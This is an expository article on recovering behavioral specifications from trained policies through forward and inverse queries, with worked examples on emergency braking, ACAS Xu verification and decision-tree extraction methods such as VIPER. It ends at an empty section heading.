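# Recovering Behavioral Specifications from Trained Policies by Forward and Inverse Queries

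## Trained policies and the two questions one can ask of them

In machine learning, a policy is a function that takes a description of a situation, called the *state* or more loosely the input, and returns an action. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The software acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the software to increase the total reward over time. Most policies that matter today are neural networks, which are functions made of many simple arithmetic steps, and training sets the constants in those steps, called the weights. Anyone who has the weights can compute what the policy does in a given state. But the weights contain nothing like the sentence "brakes when a pedestrian is near", so a person who wants such sentences has to recover them by other means.

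Automatic emergency braking is a convenient example because it is now common. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reported in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that twenty manufacturers had met a pledge to fit it to nearly all the vehicles up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States. A camera, sometimes with radar, scans the road, and software uses the readings to decide whether to brake. Real systems split this work among several components, not all of which need to be neural networks, but one can still treat the whole system as a policy. The state includes the car's speed, the distance to whatever is ahead, the light, and how a pedestrian looks to the camera. The actions are braking, at various strengths, and not braking.

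A *region* is a set of states that fit a description, such as all states with a gap under 3 metres, or all states in which someone crosses the road at night. A *behavior* is a set of actions or outputs that fit a description. For example, "brakes" is a behavior that includes both light and hard braking. A chatbot is also a policy in this sense, and thousands of different replies would count as the behavior "refuses".

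### Why scores and test results leave the matter open

Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. The return of one run is G = Σ γ^(t−1) R_t, where R_t is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because the expected return is an average over situations, it doesn't show which situations the policy fails in. Suppose a car earns 1 for handling an encounter correctly and 0 otherwise, and one encounter in a thousand involves a pedestrian in reflective clothing. A policy that fails all of those pedestrians and nobody else scores 0.999, the same as a policy that fails one encounter in a thousand at random, but the first is much more dangerous to road workers in reflective clothing.

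Test results are more detailed than an average, but they cover only the situations tested. The Honda CR-V earned an "advanced" rating in the IIHS night-time test, which uses dummies in black shirts and blue pants, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). In the experiment behind that release, Kidd and Spivey (*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, 2025) drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h toward an adult dummy, varying its clothes and the street lighting. The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of 55 trials. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, an arrangement that helps human drivers recognize a walking person, neither the CR-V nor the Mazda CX-5 slowed down at all. The Subaru Forester avoided a collision in all but one of its 53 trials.

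The CR-V's results are a reason to be wary of interpolating between tests. With the dummy in white and the car on low beams, the average speed reduction was 0% on an unlit road, 95% with 10 lux of street lighting and 62% with 20 lux. Each figure comes from only a few runs, and Kidd and Spivey did no significance testing, so the drop from 95% to 62% may be noise. The failure with the strips is harder to attribute to chance, since it recurred at every light level and in two makes of car. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows its cause. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have interpreted the strips as separate objects rather than one human form, and they worry that standard test dummies encourage manufacturers to design narrowly for the dummy.

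Later cars do better on average but still fail in the same kind of way. In tests by the motoring association AAA, summarized in *AASHTO Journal*, night-time avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, but the effect of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) state in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that, in general, testing alone is insufficient for assurance.

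### Recovered and written specifications

A *behavioral specification* is a set of statements that link whole regions to behaviors and are true of the policy as trained. A list of test results doesn't provide such statements. In AI safety, "specification" more often refers to what a system's makers want. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, defines it as the task of conveying to a system what its designers would like it to do. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind included both senses in a 2018 post, which Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. According to Analytics India Magazine, they distinguished the ideal specification (the wishes), the design specification (the blueprint) and the revealed specification (the behavior). A behavioral specification is an attempt to write down the revealed specification.

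The US government's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* is a written specification for automatic braking in cars. According to the regulator's account in AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*, cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must brake for a detected pedestrian at up to 45 mph. They must also detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that compliance was due in September 2029 and that the regulator proposed in November 2026 to delay it to September 2031.

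A counterexample affects a written requirement differently from a statement recovered from a trained policy, even if the two have the same wording. If a car is supposed to satisfy "the car brakes for pedestrians" and drives into a dummy wearing reflective strips, the written requirement still stands and the car is at fault, but the same sentence as a recovered statement is false, and whoever made it has to withdraw or narrow it.

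One can try to recover such statements in two ways. A *forward query* is a question about what the policy does in a given region, such as what this car does when a pedestrian crosses in the dark. An *inverse query* is a question about which states produce a given behavior, such as the conditions in which this car fails to brake. Both concern the same function, but an answer to one does not generally answer the other.

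### A robot that takes both questions

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents an early robotics system that handles both kinds of question. It is intended for people who work beside a robot and would learn little about its behavior even if they could inspect its control code. The system accepts questions of three forms: "What do you do when __?", "When do you do __?" and "Why didn't you do __?"

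Before it answers any questions, the system logs the controller as it runs. From the log it builds a model, which is a graph of the recorded states and the actions that led from one to the next. A programmer supplies the vocabulary as a set of predicates, which are yes/no tests on a state, each with an English name. Suppose a braking car has such a system with three predicates, and the model built from its log has five states.

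| Pedestrian ahead | Nearest object within 20 m | Dark | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | brake |
| yes | yes | yes | brake |
| yes | no | no | keep speed |
| no | yes | no | keep speed |
| no | no | yes | keep speed |

When someone asks, "When do you brake?", the system matches the question to the second template and marks the two braking states as targets and the other three as non-targets. The targets are "pedestrian, near, not dark" and "pedestrian, near, dark". They differ only in the last predicate, so dropping it merges them into "pedestrian and near". This can't be shortened further, because "pedestrian" alone would also cover the non-target in the third row, and "near" alone would cover the one in the fourth. The Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for simplifying logical formulas, does this merging systematically and finds a minimal formula that covers the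 targets and excludes the non-targets. A sentence template then turns the formula into "I brake when a pedestrian is ahead and the nearest object is within 20 metres."

To answer "What do you do when it is dark?", the system starts from the predicate instead of the action. It finds the states that satisfy the predicate, here the second and fifth rows, and reports the actions in them. To answer "Why didn't you brake?" about the third row, it compares that state with similar states in which the car did brake and reports the difference, which is that the nearest object in the third row was not within 20 metres.

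Hayes and Shah demonstrated the system on three tasks, each with a different kind of controller. A delivery robot on a grid used tabular reinforcement learning, which stores a value for each pair of state and action. A cart balancing a pole used deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces the table. A robot that inspected parts used hand-written conditional logic. The method has the advantage of working with all three because it doesn't use the controller's internal workings.

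A typical answer for the delivery robot is that it moves north when it is south of a delivery area and has the part. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) objects that such an answer gives the conditions for an action but not the agent's reason for it. The objection seems fair if the answer is meant as an explanation, but those conditions are exactly what a behavioral specification needs.

### What the answers depend on

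The more serious problem is that the conditions can only distinguish states that the predicates distinguish. A sixth state in the car's log might have a pedestrian in reflective strips nearby, in the dark, with the car keeping its speed. No predicate mentions strips, so no formula over the three predicates can tell this state from the second row. The outcome then depends on a convention. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) adapted the method to teams of robots in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They count a described state as a target if at least one action recorded in it fits the question. Under that rule, the car's answer would stay the same and omit the pedestrian it failed to brake for. To prevent this, someone would have had to think of reflective strips beforehand.

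Extra predicates cause a different problem. In a search-and-rescue task, Boggess and colleagues used a direct adaptation of the 2017 method to ask when a drone rescues the victim. The answer was that the drone does so when it detects the victim and a certain ground robot either does not detect the fire or does not detect the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle are irrelevant to the rescue, but those predicates happened to separate the recorded states. The answer also omitted that a rescue requires both a drone and a ground robot. Boggess and colleagues fixed this by using domain knowledge to select the relevant robots and predicates before minimizing. This produces much better sentences, but more of the answer now comes from what the user already knew.

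States missing from the log also affect the answer. If the third row of the table were deleted, the log would contain no distant pedestrians. "Pedestrian" alone would then separate braking from not braking, and the answer would shorten to "I brake when a pedestrian is ahead", a broader claim based on less evidence. This happens whenever the minimizer can assign unrecorded combinations to whichever side gives the shorter formula. Counting them all as non-braking would be no better justified.

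Boggess and colleagues call their model of the policy sound, meaning that every transition in it corresponds to at least one sampled decision. This guarantee applies to the log and does not extend to states that the robots never entered. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), an outside assessment of the multi-robot version, concludes that its explanations are reliable because they come directly from the module that generates the behavior. This looks too generous, because the explanations come from a sample of what that module did, sorted by predicates that someone chose.

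### Pictures and teams

Later systems answered the same questions in a different form. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, built PolicyExplainer, a visual interface that answers "Why?", "Why not?" and "When?" from a decision tree trained to imitate the policy. In one example, a robot with room for two boxes carries only one at a time, although it earns reward for every box it picks up and delivers, and nothing in the task explains this behavior. Asking when the robot picks up a box reveals that it does so only when it is holding none.

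Ten graduate students compared PolicyExplainer's interface with text answers generated from Hayes and Shah's method. All ten preferred the pictures, and several gave up on some text answers because they were too long to follow. Part of the gain came from omitting information. The text lists every condition under which an action occurs, while PolicyExplainer answers "When?" with the three branches of the tree that cover the most states, so it omits the rarest conditions first. The tree agreed with the policy on at least 99% of states, but Mishra and colleagues measured this on the states they had used to train it. For an HIV treatment policy, whose state space is continuous, those were 568 selected states. ASQ-IT, the system in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), answers a query by showing the agent's behavior instead of describing it in sentences.

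For teams of robots, the difficulty was the size of the formulas. Quine-McCluskey's worst-case running time grows as 3^n / ln n, where n is the number of yes/no variables, and each additional robot adds its own variables. On a laptop, the direct adaptation of the 2017 method exceeded a one-hour limit on "When" questions for a search-and-rescue team of four. Boggess and colleagues' filtered version took about four seconds to answer one for 19 warehouse robots. "What" questions took at most a few hundredths of a second with either version because they need no minimization. In a study with 116 participants, people who read the filtered explanations answered 5.2 of 6 questions correctly, compared with 2.3 for those who read the unfiltered ones.

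The same group next studied questions about the order of events, in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023), and then teams in which each robot acts on its own observations, without a shared clock. With such teams, one often cannot tell from the log which of two tasks came first. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) therefore allows an answer to include conditions that "may" be needed. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, all 153 conditions in the answers were marked "may". Hayes and Shah's method, applied to each robot separately, gave 267 conditions, all marked as certain. Neither set is much help to a warehouse operator, but the first set does not include an order that nobody observed.

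All of these systems work on small worlds, with a few hundred or a few thousand states and predicates that a person can name. A braking car's camera delivers millions of pixels, and a general-purpose language model accepts any text. Two comparisons between forward and inverse queries become pressing for such systems. The first is which kind of query can still be answered with a practical amount of computation as policies and their input spaces grow, and how much weaker the answer becomes. The second is which kind can support the claims made in an audit. An auditor may have to sign a statement such as "this car brakes for every pedestrian within 20 metres", or report the conditions in which it does not.

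## How the two questions are logically related

A forward query fixes a region and an inverse query fixes a behavior. Two definitions are enough to show how the answers fit together. Write π for the policy, P for a region and Q for a behavior. The *image* of P is the set of all actions that the policy takes somewhere in P:

π(P) = {π(s) : s ∈ P}

The *preimage* of Q is the set of all states in which the policy's action belongs to Q:

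π⁻¹(Q) = {s : π(s) ∈ Q}

The notation π⁻¹ doesn't mean that anyone can run the policy backwards. Many states usually lead to the same action, and the preimage collects all of them. The rule "in region P the policy does Q" means that π(P) ⊆ Q. This is true exactly when P ⊆ π⁻¹(Q), and the proof takes two lines:

- Suppose π(P) ⊆ Q. For any s in P, the action π(s) is in π(P) and therefore in Q, so s is in π⁻¹(Q).
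- Suppose P ⊆ π⁻¹(Q). Any action in π(P) is π(s) for some s in P, and since s is in π⁻¹(Q), that action is in Q.

With the complete preimage of "brakes", one can test any rule about braking by checking whether the rule's region lies inside that preimage. The image of one region gives much less information. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, note that P ⊆ π⁻¹(π(P)) for a region P, and that P is generally the smaller set. Mapping a region to its actions and then back to all the states with those actions usually gives more states than the region contained.

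### A braking network solved by hand

Suppose a small neural network decides whether a car brakes. Its inputs are the gap d to the object ahead, in metres, and the closing speed v, in metres per second, and both lie between 0 and 10. The network brakes when its score is positive:

ReLU(v − d) + ReLU(2 − d) − 1 > 0

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term is therefore active when the speed exceeds the gap, and the second when the gap is under 2 metres. To find the preimage of "brake", one can consider three ranges of the gap separately.

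- For d < 1, the second term is 2 − d, which is more than 1. The score is positive whatever the speed, so the car brakes for all v. This piece has area 10.
- For 1 ≤ d < 2, the second term is still 2 − d, but it no longer exceeds 1. The car brakes only if ReLU(v − d) > d − 1, which means v > 2d − 1. The area is the integral of 10 − (2d − 1) from 1 to 2, which is 8.
- For d ≥ 2, the second term is 0. The car brakes only if v − d > 1, which means v > d + 1. The area is the integral of 9 − d from 2 to 9, which is 24.5.

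The preimage has an area of 42.5 out of 100. Forets and Schilling show that the same approach works for any ReLU network. For any fixed set of active neurons, the network is an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant), so the preimage of a flat-sided set of outputs is a union of flat-sided pieces. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

The rule "d < 3 and v > 5 implies brake" is true because its region lies inside the preimage of {brake}. The speed needed for braking is always below 4 in this region, since 2d − 1 is below 3 in the second piece and d + 1 is below 4 in the third. The region's image is just {brake}, but the preimage of {brake} is nearly three times as large as the region, which has area 15.

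The rule "d < 5 and v > 5 implies brake" is false. At d = 4.5 and v = 5.2 the score is 0.7 + 0 − 1 = −0.3, so the car doesn't brake. The exceptions form a triangle, 4 < d < 5 and 5 < v ≤ d + 1, with area 0.5. The rule applies to a region of area 25, so it fails on 2% of that region.

### Triples, postconditions and preconditions

Computer scientists described the same relation long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare (1969) introduced a notation for statements of the form "if P is true before the program runs, Q will be true when it finishes". Such a statement is now usually written {P} C {Q}, where C is the program, and is called a Hoare triple. A rule about a policy is a Hoare triple in which the policy is the program. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) writes properties of networks this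 way, with a condition on the inputs before the call to the network and a condition on the outputs after it.

Hoare's triples guarantee a result only if the program finishes. This limitation doesn't matter for an ordinary feed-forward network, which always stops after a fixed number of arithmetic steps. His rules of consequence also apply to networks. A true rule stays true if one shrinks its region or widens its behavior, so "d < 2 and v > 6 implies brake" follows from the true rule above without checking the network again.

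A triple can be true even if its postcondition is looser than it could be or its precondition is stricter than it needs to be. The *strongest postcondition* of P is the most precise true statement about the outputs when the inputs satisfy P. The *weakest precondition* of Q is the least demanding condition on the inputs that guarantees Q, so it describes the largest set of such inputs. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, introduced weakest preconditions and contrasted them with Hoare's preconditions, which were sufficient but didn't have to be necessary. For the braking network, "d < 3 and v > 5" is sufficient for braking, while the three-piece set of area 42.5 is both necessary and sufficient. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, explicitly identify a network's strongest postcondition with the image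 and its weakest precondition with the preimage.

The two-line proof is then a special case of a fact about programs in general. Verscht and Kaminski (2023), in *Hoare-Like Triples and Kleene Algebras with Top and Tests*, state it as an equivalence: P implies the weakest precondition of Q if and only if the strongest postcondition of P implies Q. (For programs that may run forever, the equivalence needs a "liberal" version of the precondition, which also admits the states from which the program never finishes.)

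Dijkstra's rule for two statements in sequence also applies to networks. To find the weakest precondition of "first S1, then S2", one finds the weakest precondition for S2 and then uses it as the postcondition for S1. A network is a sequence of layers, so exact preimage algorithms can carry a behavior back from the output to the input in the same way, one layer at a time.

### A verdict, a witness or a whole set

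A rule fails if and only if some state in P has an action outside Q. Checking the rule is therefore the same problem as searching for an exception, and an exception is a member of

P ∩ π⁻¹(not Q)

This is already an inverse query, restricted to the region P, for the set of states that produce the behavior "not Q". The two directions differ in how much of this set a method returns. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines these as separate problems. In the first, the solver decides whether a violating input exists and returns one if so. In the second, called enumeration, it returns all violating inputs. The worst-case computation for both grows exponentially, but enumeration is harder.

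For the false braking rule, the verdict is "false", a witness is (4.5, 5.2), and the whole set is the triangle. The triangle is enough to produce a witness, and a witness is enough to settle the verdict, but neither step works in reverse. The triangle also shows how to repair the rule. All the exceptions have a gap above 4 metres, so "d ≤ 4 and v > 5 implies brake" is true. The single point (4.5, 5.2) shows only that the rule must change somewhere near that point.

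A true rule has no witness, and failing to find one proves the rule only if the search was exhaustive. A hundred test states drawn uniformly at random from the region of the false rule would all miss the triangle about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰), and would then appear to confirm the rule.

The same reasoning applies to whether a behavior can occur at all. One witness proves that it can, but proving that it can't requires showing that the preimage is empty, which is the same as proving the rule "in every state, the policy does something else". Forets and Schilling did this for a small network that they had trained to approximate x²/20 on inputs from −20 to 20. The preimage of all outputs at or below zero was empty, so the network never outputs a negative number.

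They also asked which inputs make this network output a value between 100 and 105, far above anything in its training data. The true parabola gives such values for inputs between −45.83 and −44.72 and between 44.72 and 45.83. The network gives them between −80.88 and −77.35 and between 68.46 and 71.48. A forward query could have confirmed either of the network's intervals, but someone would have had to propose the interval first, and the parabola's formula would have suggested the wrong ones. So although the two directions are logically equivalent, a forward query is easier to pose when one knows which situations matter, and an inverse query is easier when one knows only which behavior matters.

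### What approximate answers prove

Exact images and preimages often take too much computation to find, so methods return sets that are somewhat too small or too large. An approximate set can still prove something, but what it proves depends on the direction of the error.

| What a method returns | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Under-approximation of the preimage of Q | The policy does Q throughout this set, so every rule whose region lies inside it is true | Whether the policy does Q anywhere else |
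| Over-approximation of the preimage of Q | The policy never does Q outside this set, so every rule whose region extends beyond it is false | Whether the policy does Q at a given state inside |
| Over-approximation of the image of P | If the whole set lies in Q, the rule is true | If part of the set lies outside Q, whether those outputs really occur |
| Under-approximation of the image of P, such as the outputs of test runs | If one output lies outside Q, the rule is false | If all outputs lie in Q, how the untested states behave |

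The states with v > d + 1 form an under-approximation of the braking network's preimage. The second ReLU term is never negative, so leaving it out cannot raise the score, and all of these states must be braking states. This set has area 40.5, and its coverage, the share of the preimage that it captures, is about 95%. The states with v > d or d < 1 form an over-approximation. In every other state, v ≤ d and d ≥ 1, so the first term is 0, the second is at most 1, and the car doesn't brake. This larger set has area 50.5, and its purity, the share of it in which the car brakes, is about 84%.

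The smaller set, the under-approximation, is enough to prove the true test rule, since v > 5 and d < 3 imply v > d + 1. The false rule can't be proved or refuted from the two sets, because its region is not contained in the smaller set but is entirely inside the larger one. The witness (4.5, 5.2) is in the larger set but not the smaller one. When a rule can't be settled this way, a method has to report "unknown" or refine its sets. Failure to prove the rule is not evidence of an exception, because the state d = 0.5, v = 0.2 is also outside the smaller set, and the car does brake there.

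Which error is tolerable depends on whether the behavior is wanted. An auditor who must guarantee that the car brakes needs an under-approximation of the braking states. An auditor who wants to find every state where the car fails to brake needs an over-approximation of the failures. The two requirements are equivalent because the complement of an under-approximation of "brakes" is an over-approximation of "doesn't brake".

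Software verification has a parallel division. According to *Gradual Exact Logic* (2024), the postcondition in a Hoare triple over-approximates the outcomes the program can reach, which suits proofs of correctness. In a newer system called incorrectness logic, the postcondition under-approximates them, so the program can reach every error state it lists from the given inputs. *Outcome Logic* (2023) connects this to the need for true positives, meaning reported bugs that exist.

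When a rule is nearly true, reporting how much of a region it holds in is more useful than only calling it false. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines a quantitative property as the claim that the behavior occurs in at least a share p of a region's volume. The braking rule is false, but it satisfies this property for p = 0.98. An under-approximation can prove such a claim, since the true share is at least as large as the share it captures. But volume weights every combination of gap and speed equally, while a car usually encounters some combinations more often than others.

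### Policies that choose at random

So far, each policy has assigned one action to each state. Many policies instead assign a probability to each action and sample one. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) gives some reasons to want this, such as balancing exploration against exploiting what already works.

A rule about such a policy has to state a probability. Suppose the braking network brakes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is its score. In the region d < 3 and v > 5, the score is always above 1, so the true rule becomes "the car brakes with probability above 73%". If the region is widened to d < 5, the score can fall almost to −1, and the strongest true rule is "the car brakes with probability above 27%". At the old witness (4.5, 5.2), the probability is 43%. Bacci and Parker compute lower and upper bounds of this kind on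 the probability of each action, which hold for every state in a region.

These percentages are probabilities within a single state, so a rule with probability 98% may fail once in fifty attempts in that state. The 98% above is the share of a region where a rule holds, and that rule fails every time in the remaining 2%. One run without braking refutes "the car always brakes here" but not "the car brakes here with probability above 73%". Refuting the second claim requires reading the probability off the network or repeating the test many times in one state.

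The two directions remain equivalent if the behavior includes the probability threshold. The function from a state to its probability of braking is deterministic, so the set of states in which that probability is at least 0.9 is an ordinary preimage. Without a threshold, the inverse query is ambiguous. It could mean the states in which the policy *must* brake or those in which it *may*. Verscht and Kaminski discuss this distinction for programs, using the terms demonic and angelic. Neither version helps much with the usual neural policy, because its last step (a function called softmax) gives every action some positive probability, so every state fits the "may" version and no state fits the "must" version.

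Preimages also become harder to combine when the policy is stochastic. For a deterministic policy, the states that lead to braking are those that lead to light braking plus those that lead to hard braking. But if a policy chooses between light and hard braking by a coin toss, it is certain to brake, though neither kind of braking is certain. Dijkstra noted the same difference between deterministic and non-deterministic programs.

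### Policies that act in a loop

All the statements so far are *open-loop*: they concern a single decision in a given state. A car or a robot runs in a *closed loop*, where each action helps to determine the next state, and that state is the policy's next input. If E(s, a) is the state that follows when the policy takes action a in state s, then one turn of the loop is the function

T(s) = E(s, π(s))

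The reachable states are those produced by applying T repeatedly to the possible starting states. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines them this way for a given time horizon. A rule matters in operation only where its region overlaps with the reachable states.

In this example, the deterministic braking network outputs a decision every tenth of a second, and each decision to brake reduces the closing speed by 1 m/s. Starting from a gap of 10 metres at 5.2 m/s, the car coasts until it enters the region covered by the false rule at a gap of 4.80 metres. It doesn't brake there or at 4.28 metres, but it does at 3.76 metres, which lowers its speed to 4.2 m/s and takes it out of the region. The rule therefore fails in two of the three states the car visits in the region, although the exceptions make up only 2% of the area. The car still stops safely, with 0.94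 metres to spare, after braking slightly later than the rule requires and then continuing in short bursts.

If every journey started at 5 m/s or less and the car never sped up, no state with v > 5 would arise. The false rule would then have no exceptions in practice, and the true rule would never apply. The car can also crash even when the true rule holds. With brakes a tenth as strong and a starting speed of 9 m/s, the same network starts braking with less than 8 metres left, but the car needs about 40 metres to stop. Weakening the brakes doesn't change the network or its preimage, so determining whether the car hits anything also requires information about the brakes.

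ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system under development that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn. Researchers proposed a set of 45 neural networks to replace its very large lookup table. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed exact preimages for one of these networks on two-dimensional slices of its input space. They found a band of positions, with the other aircraft behind and to the left, where the network advises a weak left turn, toward the other aircraft. This open-loop finding doesn't establish that the network is unsafe, because it may advise something else a second later.

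Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, posed the inverse query for the whole loop by asking which starting positions lead to a near-collision. They began with all states in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and at the same altitude. They then worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only predecessors in which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the next state. This amounts to taking the preimage under T repeatedly. To make this feasible, they rounded the inputs to a grid and ran the networks on each grid point.

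The search usually found near-collisions in less than a minute, and these also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding. In one, the system turned back an aircraft that was already moving away from the other's path. Random simulation was much worse at finding such cases. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced an average of only 0.07 near-collisions.

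With the aircraft's own speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the search found no path to a near-collision, which proved the system safe under those conditions. The search took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. The proof applies to the version with rounded inputs, not the original networks. It also assumes that sensors are perfect, the advice is followed instantly and the other aircraft flies straight. These assumptions favor the system, which weakens the proof and makes the near-collisions more concerning.

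Reachability is harder to determine for a policy with memory, because its action depends on both the current observation and a hidden state that summarizes what it has observed so far. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore counts an exception only if some real history could have produced the hidden state in which it occurs. Marzari and colleagues point out that standard methods over-approximate the set of possible hidden states and can't identify which of them a real history could produce. If such a method finds no exception, the rule holds for every real history, but any exception it finds may depend on a hidden state that the policy could never reach.

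## Extracting readable rules from control policies

A common way to extract rules from a policy is to train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the policy, and read the rules off the surrogate. The surrogate is usually a decision tree. Each internal node tests the state, for example whether the gap is under 2 metres, and each leaf names an action. Every leaf gives a rule whose region is the set of states that pass all the tests on the path from the root to that leaf, and whose behavior is the leaf's action.

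A tree assigns an action to every state, so it can answer both forward and inverse queries. For a forward query, one finds the leaves that a region overlaps. For an inverse query, one collects the leaves labelled "brake" to estimate the preimage of braking. This estimate may include states where the policy doesn't brake and omit states where it does, so on its own it isn't guaranteed to be either an under-approximation or an over-approximation.

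The standard measure of a surrogate is fidelity, the share of states on which it agrees with the policy. The braking network from the previous section shows how much fidelity depends on the choice of states. The condition v > d + 1, used there as an under-approximation of braking, can serve as the surrogate. If all combinations of gap and speed count equally, it agrees with the network on 98% of them, and all the disagreements are at gaps under 2 metres. If the test states came from drives in which the gap never fell below 2 metres, the measured fidelity would be 100%, even though the surrogate would still make the same errors at smaller gaps.

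### VIPER

The best-known extraction method for control policies is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It improves on fitting a tree to states and actions recorded while the network runs, which tends to fail when the tree has to control the system itself. A small mistake by the tree leads to a state slightly off the network's usual path. The recordings contain few such states, so the next mistake is likely to be larger. For instance, if a network balances a pole well, the pole is nearly upright in the recordings, and a tree can't learn from them what the network does when the pole leans.

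VIPER therefore collects states from the tree's own runs:

1. Run the current tree in the task and record the states it visits. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network runs instead.
2. Ask the network what it would do in each of these states, and add the answers to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Give each state the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), where the minimum is over all actions a. Q(s, a) is the return the network can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy. V(s) is the same quantity for the network's own action. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible mistake in that state.
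4. Draw a new training set from the data, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and fit a tree to it with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm.
5. Repeat, and at the end keep the tree that performs best in validation.

The first two steps come from DAgger, an older imitation method, and VIPER adds the weights. If the network has no Q-function, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to each action.

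A corridor example in the paper shows why the mismatches are weighted. The network walks left and, just before the end, steps down through an exit to collect a reward of T. A surrogate that always walks left disagrees with the network only at the exit, but earns nothing. A surrogate that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere, but earns nearly T because there is another reward at the right-hand end. Counting mismatches favors the first surrogate, while weighting them by lost reward favors the second. The second is the correct choice for someone who needs a working controller, but as a description of the network it is wrong in almost every state.

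The results were strong for 2018. A tree with 769 nodes, and so 385 rules (one per leaf), played Atari Pong with a perfect score of 21. DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. A simplified version of Pong took 31 nodes, and keeping a pole upright on a moving cart took 3, which is a single yes/no test. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. These scores all measure return. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that could replace networks because trees are much easier to verify. A replacement has to perform well but doesn't have to act identically.

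### Slanted regions and nearest points

VIPER's trees test one feature at a time, so their regions are boxes, which fit slanted boundaries poorly. For gaps from 2 to 9 metres, the braking network brakes when v > d + 1. A tree can approximate this line by a staircase with one speed threshold per metre of gap, which takes seven steps and misclassifies an area of 1.75. Halving the error takes twice as many steps. Garrido-Merchán (2026) proves in *From Black Box to Executable Logic* that with n features and B intervals per feature, the error on a slanted boundary shrinks only in proportion to 1/B, while the number of rules grows in proportion to B^(n−1). With ten intervals, that is on the order of ten rules for two features and ten million for eight.

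ORCAID, the method of Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), avoids the staircase by allowing slanted tests such as v − d > 1. It is designed for continuous actions, such as motor torque, so each leaf holds a linear function of the state instead of a fixed action. The algorithm first runs the policy, clusters the visited states so that frequent ones don't dominate, and adds noise to cover nearby states. To split a region, it draws many random planes through the data, fits a linear function on each side, and keeps the plane with the smallest squared error, refining it if the error is too large. It then merges neighboring regions that can share a linear function and simplifies their conditions with Quine-McCluskey, which Hayes and Shah's robot also used. Like VIPER, it runs the surrogate and adds states where the surrogate's action differs widely from the policy's.

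On Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, ORCAID in one example produced two rules that performed as well as the original policy. Larger tasks need far more rules. For half-cheetah, the best model had a depth of six, which allows up to 64 regions before merging, and contained about 3,200 conditions and coefficients. It earned 78% of the policy's return. An ordinary tree with box-shaped regions was almost twice as large and earned 47%.

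Another way to draw regions is to pick reference points and assign every state to the nearest one, which gives a Voronoi diagram. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, fit one linear controller to each region. They start with a single region and add points where its controller does badly. They find these places using the critic, the part of the trained system that estimates Q. Among states far enough from the existing reference point, they take those where the critic gives the linear controller's action a low value, cluster them, and place new points at the cluster centers. A low value can also mean that the state is bad whatever the controller does, so some of the new regions may not be needed to imitate the policy.

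One of their Mountain Car models has three regions. In the middle one, with x for position and v for velocity, the force is

F = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567

When the car is at rest at x = −0.6, F is about −0.46, so the car pushes left, up the nearer slope. When it is at the same place but moving right at 0.03, F is about 0.74, so it pushes right. The formula directly shows this rocking strategy. Lunar Lander required about 56 regions on average. BipedalWalker, a simulated walking robot, required 117 and kept only 72% of the return. Choosing the new points at random gave about three times as many regions on both tasks.

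### Logic programs and sentences

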